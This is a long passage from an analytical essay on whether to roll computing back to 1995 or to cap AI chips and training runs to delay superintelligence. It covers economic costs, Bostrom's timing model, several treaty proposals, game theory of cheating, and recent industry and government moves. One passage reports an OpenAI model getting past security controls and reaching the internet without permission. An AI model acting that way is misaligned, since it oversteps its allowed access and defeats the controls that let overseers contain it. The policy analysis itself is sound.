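American output per hour has risen by about 80 per cent since 1995. If information technology produced a third of that growth, undoing its contribution would lower output per hour by about 18 per cent, back to roughly its level in the early 2010s. The American economy would then lose about $5 trillion a year, several times the one-off cost of buying back the world's AI data centres.

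This rough guess may be too high, because a rollback would leave people with some computers and with better software. It may also be too low, because companies have reorganised themselves around their computers, and much of that reorganisation would be useless without the hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that each dollar spent on hardware goes with ten dollars of extra company value.

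Output also leaves out most of the value of free services. Economists measure this value as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. *How much is social media worth?* cites an estimate that eBay's users gained $7 billion of consumer surplus in 2003, with a median of $4 per transaction.

In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers asked American internet users whether they would give up one kind of service for a year for a given sum. They asked each person one question and varied the sum, collecting about 65,000 answers in the summers of 2016 and 2017. The median is the sum at which half the people would accept.

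| Service | Median yearly payment, 2017 | With computers of 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 | For a much smaller Web |
| Email | $8,414 | Yes, without large attachments |
| Digital maps | $3,648 | On a PC, without live traffic |
| Online video | $1,173 | No |
| Online shopping | $842 | Yes, but slow |
| Social media | $322 | Mostly text |
| Online music | $168 | No, but people could buy CDs |
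| Instant messaging | $155 | Yes |

Search and email, the two services people valued most, both existed in 1995. Taken at face value, the table suggests that people would keep a good deal of what they care about if they accepted smaller, slower versions.

The sums are uncertain, because nobody in these surveys had to give anything up. The researchers also ran an experiment in which Facebook users chose whether to stay off the site for a month in exchange for money. They carried out the choice of one person in every 200, paying those who had agreed to stay off. The median user wanted $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. At $38 a month, a year without Facebook comes to about $450, more than the survey's figure for all social media together. The samples differed, since the experiment included only Facebook users, but the results still show how much the answer depends on whom researchers ask and how.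 In a smaller experiment, European students wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month.

The figures in the table also shouldn't be added up, because each person imagined losing one service while keeping the rest, and while everyone else kept all of them. If only one worker had no email, she might lose her job, which could be why the figure for email is so high. If nobody had email, her employer would have to find another way to reach her. But if the other services disappeared too, she would lose the alternatives she was counting on, such as messaging apps.

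### Getting back to 1995

These estimates describe a world that has already adjusted to older computers. The transition could be much worse, because people have shut down or forgotten many of the systems that did the work of today's computers in 1995. Swedes now use cash for only about one shop purchase in ten. British telephone companies plan to switch off the old analogue network in January 2027. Hospitals have got rid of their film X-ray equipment, and many bank branches have closed.

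In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 per cent of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, although engineers repaired most of the machines within days. A rollback would permanently remove all of today's Windows machines.

Governments could reduce the damage by providing replacements first, but at the rate of PC sales in 1995, replacing the Windows devices now in use would take 23 years. Programmers would also have to rewrite nearly all software. Windows 11, for example, needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, about 500 times what a typical new PC had at the start of 1995. For comparison, the consultancy Gartner estimated that fixing the year 2000 bug, which mostly meant changing how existing programs stored dates, would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion.

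The world also has over 8 billion people, compared with 5.7 billion in 1995, and they depend on computers to order and deliver their food. A careless rollback could kill a great many of them, and doing it carefully might take decades, during which the modern computers not yet replaced could run AI.

### Cures that come later

A rollback would delay the benefits of advanced AI along with its dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make those dangers widely known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but he now argues that delay would also do serious harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence under human control could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

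Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left to live. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, people would still die from accidents and other causes, but they would live for about 1,400 years on average. Suppose building superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, and otherwise leads to this medicine. The average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97 per cent.

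People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom uses a formula to weigh the deaths during the wait against the fall in risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and researchers cut the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years. If it starts at 95 per cent and they cut it by only a hundredth each year, the best wait is about 31 years. He concludes that long delays make sense only when the risk is very high and safety research progresses at certain intermediate speeds.

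The usual reply is that this calculation leaves out all future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. Bostrom does not dispute the point. When he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he warned that it omits other important factors, and a commenter there, apparently Bostrom himself, declined to call its focus on existing people the correct view. His 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely and future people count. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that risks of a few per cent, far below Bostrom's 97 per cent, could be rational for humanity to take.

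The result of applying Bostrom's formula to a rollback depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose a rollback lasts fifty years, safety research cuts the risk to 1 per cent in that time, and people meanwhile live as long as they do now. The table shows how high today's risk must be for the rollback to be the better choice.

| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence would extend remaining life to 1,400 years | 70 per cent |
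| It would extend remaining life to 60 years | 24 per cent |
| It would not extend life | 0.3 per cent |
| 1,400 years, and future generations count | 1.1 per cent |

The last row assumes that, if humanity survives, 10 billion people will be alive at any time for the next million years. They would so outnumber the people alive today that almost any reduction in the risk of extinction justifies the wait. For people alive today, whether the wait is worthwhile depends mainly on how many years superintelligence would add to their lives, which nobody knows.

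Bostrom's formula also exaggerates how much people would lose by waiting. It gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, compared with a real figure of about 62 million. Nearly half of the people alive today would probably survive a fifty-year rollback, not 29 per cent as in the formula. Correcting for this lowers the 70 per cent in the first row to about 50 per cent. The old and the sick would still have much more to lose from waiting than the young. Drug research would also be slower on 1995 computers, which would add to their losses by delaying any treatment for ageing that people might have found without superintelligence.

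The same calculation can include the harm done by the transition. If only existing people count, a rollback that killed 1 per cent of them, or 80 million people, would be about as bad as a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Bostrom also warns that a pause could cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources, which would make conflict more likely.

The figures in all four rows depend on the assumption that fifty years of research would make superintelligence much safer. If the research left the risk unchanged, the break-even risk in the first and last rows would rise to 97 per cent, because waiting would no longer improve the chances of future generations. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a nearly finished system to test, and nobody could build one on the computers of 1995. Berglas thought that research into friendly AI could continue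 on weak hardware, but it would have to be mostly theoretical.

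## Would a narrower limit on AI chips do the same job?

Most of what people would lose in a return to 1995 depends on computers, such as those in phones and hospital scanners, that play no part in training AI. Many people who fear superintelligence therefore want to limit only AI chips and large training runs. Four of their plans give numbers, and all four assume that dangerous AI will keep needing far more compute than people have at home.

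### A treaty led by the United States and China

The strictest of the four is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence until researchers could make it safe, which might take decades.

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would ban anything larger. GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would have needed approval, and GPT-4 used about twenty times the limit.

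Between 50 and 100 existing models are also over the limit. Many have public weights, so governments could not stop people from running them. The treaty would instead limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, to prevent large changes to them. Scher and colleagues chose limits below the current frontier because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they wanted a margin in case methods improve.

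The treaty would also limit chips. Within 120 days, any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a site that its government had declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Using 8-bit numbers and running at half their peak speed, they could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Few hobbyists own that much hardware. But the definition covers chips in the same building, so a gaming café with 200 high-end PCs might have to register.

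Most other uses of AI would stay legal. Companies could keep running existing chatbots in declared data centres, and factories could keep making AI chips under inspection. Researchers could develop AI for particular tasks such as medical diagnosis, and the coalition could let some of these projects, including work on self-driving cars, exceed the training limit. Members would not supply chips to countries that stayed out of the coalition.

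### Caps on running AI as well as training it

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the AI-risk non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposes a much higher limit in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He would cap the total computation behind any AI model's output at 10^27 FLOP, which is a thousand times the draft treaty's limit and fifty times the computation used to train GPT-4. Companies would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP.

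He would also cap the speed at which an AI system runs at 10^20 FLOP/s. The whole Colossus data centre had this peak speed when it opened, so the cap would affect only enormous systems. Unlike the treaty's training limits, it would apply when a company improves a model's answers by letting it compute for longer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that this practice could undermine rules that count only training.

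Aguirre wants the chips themselves to enforce the caps. Many phones already run only software that the manufacturer has approved. An AI chip could similarly connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop working after a set amount of computation until a regulator renewed its licence.

He does not think caps at this level would be enough. They are meant to prevent runaway development of superintelligence, and he concedes that they probably would not prevent a weaker AGI that could still do great harm. He would therefore make developers strictly liable for damage caused by systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and in some cases hold individuals criminally liable. He hopes companies would then choose not to build such systems until they could control them.

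### A pause of one or two years

In January 2025, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggested a temporary limit. According to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a global soft pause button to cut AI*, he wants governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks people working as if in wartime could achieve in one year what might otherwise take a hundred.

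Each industrial AI machine would contain a trusted chip that needed up to three signatures every week from international bodies, at least one of them non-military. The machines would stop if the signatures stopped. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the signatories could not secretly keep a favoured country's data centres running.

Machines already in use do not have this chip. If every new machine had it, and the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling each year as it did in 2025, a shutdown could remove 90 per cent of that compute after about two years and 99 per cent after about four. The remaining machines would have about as much compute as the world had when the programme began. Buterin's pause would therefore return AI compute to its level of two to four years earlier, and keep it there for a year or two.

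Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, also gives a reason to distrust fixed thresholds. A Californian bill had targeted models that cost over $100 million to train, but DeepSeek then reported training its V3 model for about $6 million. A shutdown of all large AI machines avoids this problem, because nobody has to decide which models are dangerous. Buterin would not support a permanent halt, because he thinks that delaying technology in general does enormous harm and that, in a free world, people who find ways around the rules would gain an advantage.

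### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The announcement of *AI 2040* calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 without the delay.

In the AI 2040 plan, the American government decides in the late 2020s that it can't control AI while racing against China. Each country then declares its computers, and the whole world stops training new models while governments negotiate (hardlyworking1, *Executive summary*). Existing AI systems stay in use (Buteau, *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*). Training later resumes under joint supervision, and companies slowly make their models more capable. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising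 an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the plan includes another pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts.

*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, reports that audited sites would hold at least 98.5 per cent of AI chips. Eventually, either the United States or China could stop the chips in those sites at any time. The other 1.5 per cent could still be a lot. In late 2025, 1.5 per cent of all AI compute was equal to about 225,000 H100 chips, more than twice what Colossus had when it opened.

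Unlike a rollback, Plan A would let the world's compute grow enormously. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critical review, reports that the plan would let compute production grow at most fourfold a year. The American limit in 2032 would be 5 billion H100s, more than 300 times the world's AI compute in late 2025.

### What ordinary users would keep

All four plans would let people keep their phones and laptops, and nearly everything else that a 1995-level limit would take away. For users, the plans differ mainly in the AI that would be available. Under the treaty, general chatbots would stay about as capable as they are now. During Buterin's pause, companies would have 1% to 10% of their compute, so they would have to ration AI or charge much more for it. Aguirre's caps and Plan A would allow better models than today's.

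Some critics of Plan A expect it to require a surveillance state. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares the plan's rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but has not led to dictatorship. He guesses that the plan would move the AI chip industry from about the middle of American industries, ranked by regulation, to the most heavily regulated 5 per cent.

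Alexander admits one real loss of freedom. After 2030, companies could no longer release the weights of new models for anyone to download. Plan A would require them to publish their methods instead, so that other companies with enough compute could build similar models. He worries that a government might adopt the ban, which concentrates power, without the duty to publish.

According to the plan, training one frontier model would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could gather secretly. But if production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments would start to limit ordinary devices too. They would introduce tradable permits, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or do both. Alexander expects this to happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner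 if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

### Why the threshold has to fall

Like Yudkowsky's ceiling on training compute, the treaty's limits would have to fall as methods improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. To keep models from becoming more capable, the coalition would have to cut both its training limit and the number of chips people may own without declaring them at the same rate.

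The treaty's limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would be over the limit. After about four and a half years, the limit would fall below the speed of a high-end 2023 gaming PC, which is about a tenth of an H100's. Governments would then have to register or remove home computers, which the narrower plans were meant to avoid.

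The table shows how long the limit would take to fall to the speed of various machines, assuming that chips get no faster. It includes two slower rates of progress, the slowest of which is about the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for small training runs.

| Machine | Methods improve 3 times a year | 2 times a year | 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 2.5 years | 4 years | 11 years |
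| High-end gaming PC | 4.6 years | 7 years | 19 years |
| Smartphone | 9 years | 14 years | 37 years |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel, the fastest computer of 1995 | 10 years | 16 years | 42 years |
| Desktop with a 100 MHz Pentium | 17 years | 27 years | 72 years |

If methods improve at the fastest rate, a limit that starts at 16 H100s would fall to the speed of the best supercomputer of 1995, which is 67,000 times slower, in about ten years. Starting at the 1995 speed would therefore gain only about ten years. If methods improve only 1.3 times a year, it would gain 42 years.

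The limit might reach home computers later than the first column indicates, because a gaming PC could be fast enough to train a model but have too little memory. Suppose it spent two years training a model to match today's 10^24 FLOP models, using methods 160 times as efficient. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens of text per weight, the model would have 7 billion weights, and training it would take around 115 gigabytes of memory. The best gaming cards have 32 gigabytes. If models kept shrinking as methods improved, an equally capable one would fit on such a card about two years later.

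The treaty's limits also include a large safety margin. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five hundred times the treaty's limit, and those models had not escaped human control. If the coalition allowed models as capable as these, it could start the limit on undeclared chips at 8,000 H100s. At the fastest rate, this would postpone the registration of gaming PCs by less than six years. Raising the chip limit to match Aguirre's training cap, which is a thousand times the treaty's, would gain only slightly more time, although his plan has no similar rule for small clusters.

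Progress might also slow under a cap, since part of it depends on larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that people can mistake the growing benefit of one method, such as the transformer, for a series of new discoveries. But the treaty would allow runs of 10^24 FLOP, far larger than the small runs that showed a gain of only 1.3 times a year. The true rate might therefore lie between the extremes in the table.

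Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at once. A coalition that lowered its limits every year might not react in time. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

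Aguirre accepts that the drift could happen. He writes that faster hardware would bring smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps even single graphics processors, under his caps, and that better methods might require lower caps or make compute largely irrelevant. He still thinks the plan would be worthwhile because it would gain time. Plan A has the same weakness. If methods improved threefold every year for five years, the share of the world's devices needed to train a model equal to today's frontier would fall from 5 to 10 per cent to between 0.02 and 0.04 per cent, or roughly 2 to 3 million phones and computers. Criminals have secretly taken over more devices than that, but they would still have to get the devices to train a model together over slow connections. The largest training run spread over separate sites so far has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used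 AI chips.

### Banning research

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes AI more efficient, to keep the threshold from falling so far. They say such bans are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to avoid monitoring home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

The treaty would restrict work on making general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on methods for training AI across many small sites, better ways of making AI chips, and designs for more efficient chips. The coalition would allow some of this work under supervision and prohibit the rest, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list.

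Scher and colleagues point to earlier restrictions on dangerous knowledge. Under a 1946 American law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside the government. In 1975, geneticists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed not to do some especially dangerous DNA experiments. Restricting AI research might be manageable because few people lead it. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

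The treaty would leave these people with plenty of compute for experiments. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s could repeat the training of the smaller version of the original transformer in about seven minutes, instead of the months it would have taken in 1995. Governments would therefore have to stop people from doing experiments that their computers could easily run.

Berglas turned to hardware because he thought governments could not enforce such a ban. A few people with ordinary computers might discover a method that makes the chip limits useless, and Scher and colleagues admit that such small projects would be hard to detect. The ban would therefore be weakest against the discoveries that would most damage the treaty, though it would work better against large companies, which need many staff and a lot of equipment.

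The precedents are also mixed. Until 1996, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules, but the encryption program PGP spread around the world after Phil Zimmermann released it in 1991. In 1979, the American government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the magazine published the article. The Supreme Court has therefore never ruled on whether the secrecy law violates freedom of speech.

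The coalition would also have to decide which research to ban. A team that found a more efficient way to train a model for designing medicines might discover that it worked for chatbots too. Safety research could cause the same problem, since people who understood how a model works might see how to improve it. A broad ban would delay the research meant to make superintelligence safe, while a narrow one would let more efficient methods through.

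Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. It is based on the view that algorithms are too hard to contain because they are only information. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how, under the plan, the United States and China would agree to let each other see all their AI research. Neither country would then have to fear that the other had a secret method, and regulators could respond to new methods. The plan would also try to slow the improvement of algorithms by having companies get most of their progress from larger training runs.

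A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement objected that unrestricted research could defeat the limits on clusters, because anyone who had hidden some chips could use the best published methods on them. Keeping those methods secret would deny them to a hidden project, but it would also make it harder for governments to know how many hidden chips were too many.

### If the limit failed

A country that abandoned the treaty would already have the chips to train a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues use "breakout time" to mean the time between starting such an attempt and succeeding. They concede that keeping existing chips could make the breakout time short, whereas a country that had to rebuild the whole supply chain might need a decade or more. They would still keep the chips, because people benefit from existing AI and because they expect inspectors to notice an attempt early enough for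 other countries to stop it.

The next table shows how long all the AI compute available under each plan, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, would take to do 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's proposed maximum. Nobody could use all of that compute for one training run, so the times are useful only for comparing the plans.

| Plan | AI compute available, in H100s | Time to do 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 level for the whole world | 30 | 2,600 years |
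| Buterin's pause, with a 99 per cent cut | 150,000 | 6 months |
| Buterin's pause, with a 90 per cent cut | 1.5 million | 19 days |
| The draft treaty, with the chips of late 2025 | 15 million | 2 days |
| Plan A, United States only, in 2032 | 5 billion | 8 minutes |

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* mainly objects that Plan A would let compute build up while software progress was paused. The pause would start in about 2030, and compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The extra compute might help researchers make AI safer. But if the agreement broke down in 2040, companies could use ten thousand times as much compute to improve their AI as in 2030, and AI could then advance much faster than if nobody had paused. Kokotajlo himself sees about a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

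Buterin's pause is designed to end after a year or two, when all the machines would come back on. If methods improved threefold each year during a two-year pause, companies could then do nine times as much with the same compute. The pause would help only if people had used the time to prepare.

A 1995-level limit would give other countries more time to respond if someone began rebuilding chip factories. It would do worse than the treaty if someone had hidden modern chips before the rollback. A secret data centre with 100,000 H100s would have over 3,000 times as much computing power as everyone else combined, and no other country could quickly build anything to match it. Under the treaty, it would have less than 1 per cent of the world's AI compute.

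## Why would countries and companies break such an agreement?

A country that gave up its modern computers might later build a hidden data centre to gain a lead over its rivals, or because it feared that one of them had already done so. Companies would face the same temptations on a smaller scale, and their response would depend largely on how dangerous they thought AI was.

### When cheating pays

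Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two countries have agreed not to build superintelligence, and each country's leaders score every outcome. Human extinction scores 0, and life under the agreement scores 60. If people can control superintelligence, a country scores 80 for building it alone, 40 if both countries build it, and 20 if only its rival does. These scores are illustrative.

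If the leaders think superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, they will reduce the last three scores by a tenth. One country's scores then look like this, and its rival's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Rival keeps the agreement | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 60 | 18 |
| Break it | 72 | 36 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country scores higher by breaking the agreement, whether its rival keeps it (72 instead of 60) or breaks it (36 instead of 18). Both therefore break it and score 36 each, although they would each have scored 60 if both had kept it.

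Now suppose the leaders put the chance of extinction at 60 per cent.

| | Rival keeps the agreement | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 60 | 8 |
| Break it | 32 | 16 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Neither country gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, so both have reason to keep the agreement if they trust each other. Without trust the agreement collapses, because a country that expects its rival to cheat scores 16 by cheating too and only 8 by keeping it.

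With these scores, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of extinction reaches 25 per cent. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Two governments that shared his estimate could still be in a prisoner's dilemma. But the scores make extinction only 20 points worse than losing to a rival. If leaders scored extinction at minus 1,000, the game would change at about 2 per cent.

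Rivalry can push leaders to take dangerous risks with AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They contrast such risk-taking with the caution before the first atomic bomb test, when some scientists feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million.

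The tables assume that extinction is equally likely whether one country builds superintelligence or both do. If each project instead carried a separate 60 per cent risk of extinction, a country whose rival was building superintelligence would score 6.4 for building it too and 8 for staying out, so it would hold back.

Countries often keep agreements that they could profit from breaking, because their partners can punish them later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that this deterrent works only if the partners will still be able to punish a violation. A country that controlled a superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to punish.

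### Why a rollback would be harder to keep

Countries and companies would gain more by cheating on a rollback than on a limit on AI chips alone, because hidden modern chips would give them a much larger lead. Even 1,000 H100s would have over 30 times the compute of the rest of the world combined. They would fit in about 125 servers and cost around $30 million at present prices, so many companies could afford them.

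To include this in the scores, suppose that under a rollback, being the only country to build superintelligence is worth 100, because nobody could catch up for years. Suppose also that life under the agreement is worth only 50, because people have lost most of their computers. The next table shows how confident a country would have to be that its rival was complying for complying to be the better choice.

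| Believed chance of extinction | Limit on AI chips only | Return to 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | No confidence is enough | No confidence is enough |
| 30 per cent | 78 per cent | No confidence is enough |
| 60 per cent | 22 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 4 per cent | 5 per cent |

Leaders who thought the risk of disaster was 30 per cent might keep an agreement to limit AI chips but break one to return computing to its 1995 level. Only leaders who were almost certain of disaster would find the two agreements about equally easy to keep.

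The table leaves out the temptation to use modern computers for work unrelated to superintelligence. Even at the 64-bit precision that scientists use, one server with eight H100s is over 2,000 times as fast as the Numerical Wind Tunnel. A government could use such a server to design weapons, steer drones or search satellite pictures for missile launchers, and an oil company could use it to map underground rock. None of this would endanger humanity, so leaders might cheat even if they were sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. A limit on AI chips alone would create much less temptation, because everyone could still do such work on other modern computers.

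The best time to cheat would be before the rollback began. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored. Countries could destroy their chips in stages, so that none had to trust the others with everything at once, but hidden chips would matter more at each stage as the declared stock shrank. If the world halved its declared stock of 15 million H100s every year while one country hid 150,000, the hidden chips would start as 1 per cent of the total and outnumber the declared ones after seven years.

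### What AI companies did alone

In February 2026, when AI companies were under no binding agreement to pause, Semafor reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had dropped its own pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In either game, a company that expects its rivals to carry on would drop such a pledge, so the change is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would keep an agreement that bound everyone.

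Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, after one of them got past security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company also says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Companies can evidently accept some loss after a safety incident, but one company's pause isn't evidence that it would give up its chips.

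Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and democratic governments to work with industry to control the pace of AI. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

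They gave up nothing by endorsing a slower pace. A few days later, Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of the leading AI start-ups could in theory slow down at any time, and listed competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as the obstacles to doing so together.

Amodei made a larger sacrifice on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law on the most advanced AI, and Anthropic postponed the main stage of training its next model from November to January. The company said it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. Smaller experiments continued. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile blog post, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

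Anthropic is also testing a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants this delay because he fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors faster than people can check them. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. He will therefore accept roughly four to six times as much delay if his competitors have to accept it too, as one would expect in a stag hunt.

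Other companies did not follow at once. Freedom Bunker reports that Google, whose AI chief had supported Amodei's call in September, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google broke no promise, and it may have finished training those models before Amodei wrote his first essay, but Anthropic could not have counted on it to wait.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Altman and Brockman suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. OpenAI has decided to publish its own progress on this measure. If rivals believed the published figures, they could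 see roughly how fast OpenAI was progressing.

None of these companies has proposed a rollback. Amodei considers even a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can make it safe, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they could not. Yudkowsky thinks that whoever builds superintelligence with present methods will die with everyone else, so he sees no value in a lead. This disagreement about danger separates the two games.

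Amodei also argues that a company with good safety practices can lead its competitors to improve theirs by example, and that it does this best when it is ahead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by racing to stay ahead, Anthropic also makes its competitors race. Both effects are plausible, since a company can copy its rival's safety tests and still train its next model sooner.

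Some employees want to limit AI more than their employers do. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, says that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Employees can make cheating harder, since a company can't secretly train a large model without them, but they could also leave for a company with the ambitions their employer used to have.

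### What governments did

In the United States, President Trump has resisted binding limits on AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology and calls it almost completely good, though he says people have to watch some bad elements. A leader who sees so little danger has little reason to give up a lead.

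On 29 September, Trump hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only AI that surpasses people. The accord is voluntary, and the companies promised to police themselves. Amodei notes that it advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's commitment to admit independent evaluators. But Ya Libnan reports that eleven weeks after his first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. The accord might help companies that already want to be careful learn about one another, but it gives a company that wants to race no reason to stop.

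The American and Chinese governments also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, its aims include preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models and warning each other of serious incidents. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in China in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed people must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

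Talks like these help in a stag hunt, where each side needs to know what the other intends, but they achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would cheat even if it trusted the other completely. The two governments have not publicly discussed limiting the power of AI, let alone removing computers. The United States is still restricting China's access to the best chips, so Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to freeze computing was meant to preserve an American lead.

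Other politicians want more. British prime minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. US Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. These calls make a limit on advanced AI easier to imagine than it was a year ago, but none of them includes giving up ordinary computers.

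### Investors, lobbyists and voters

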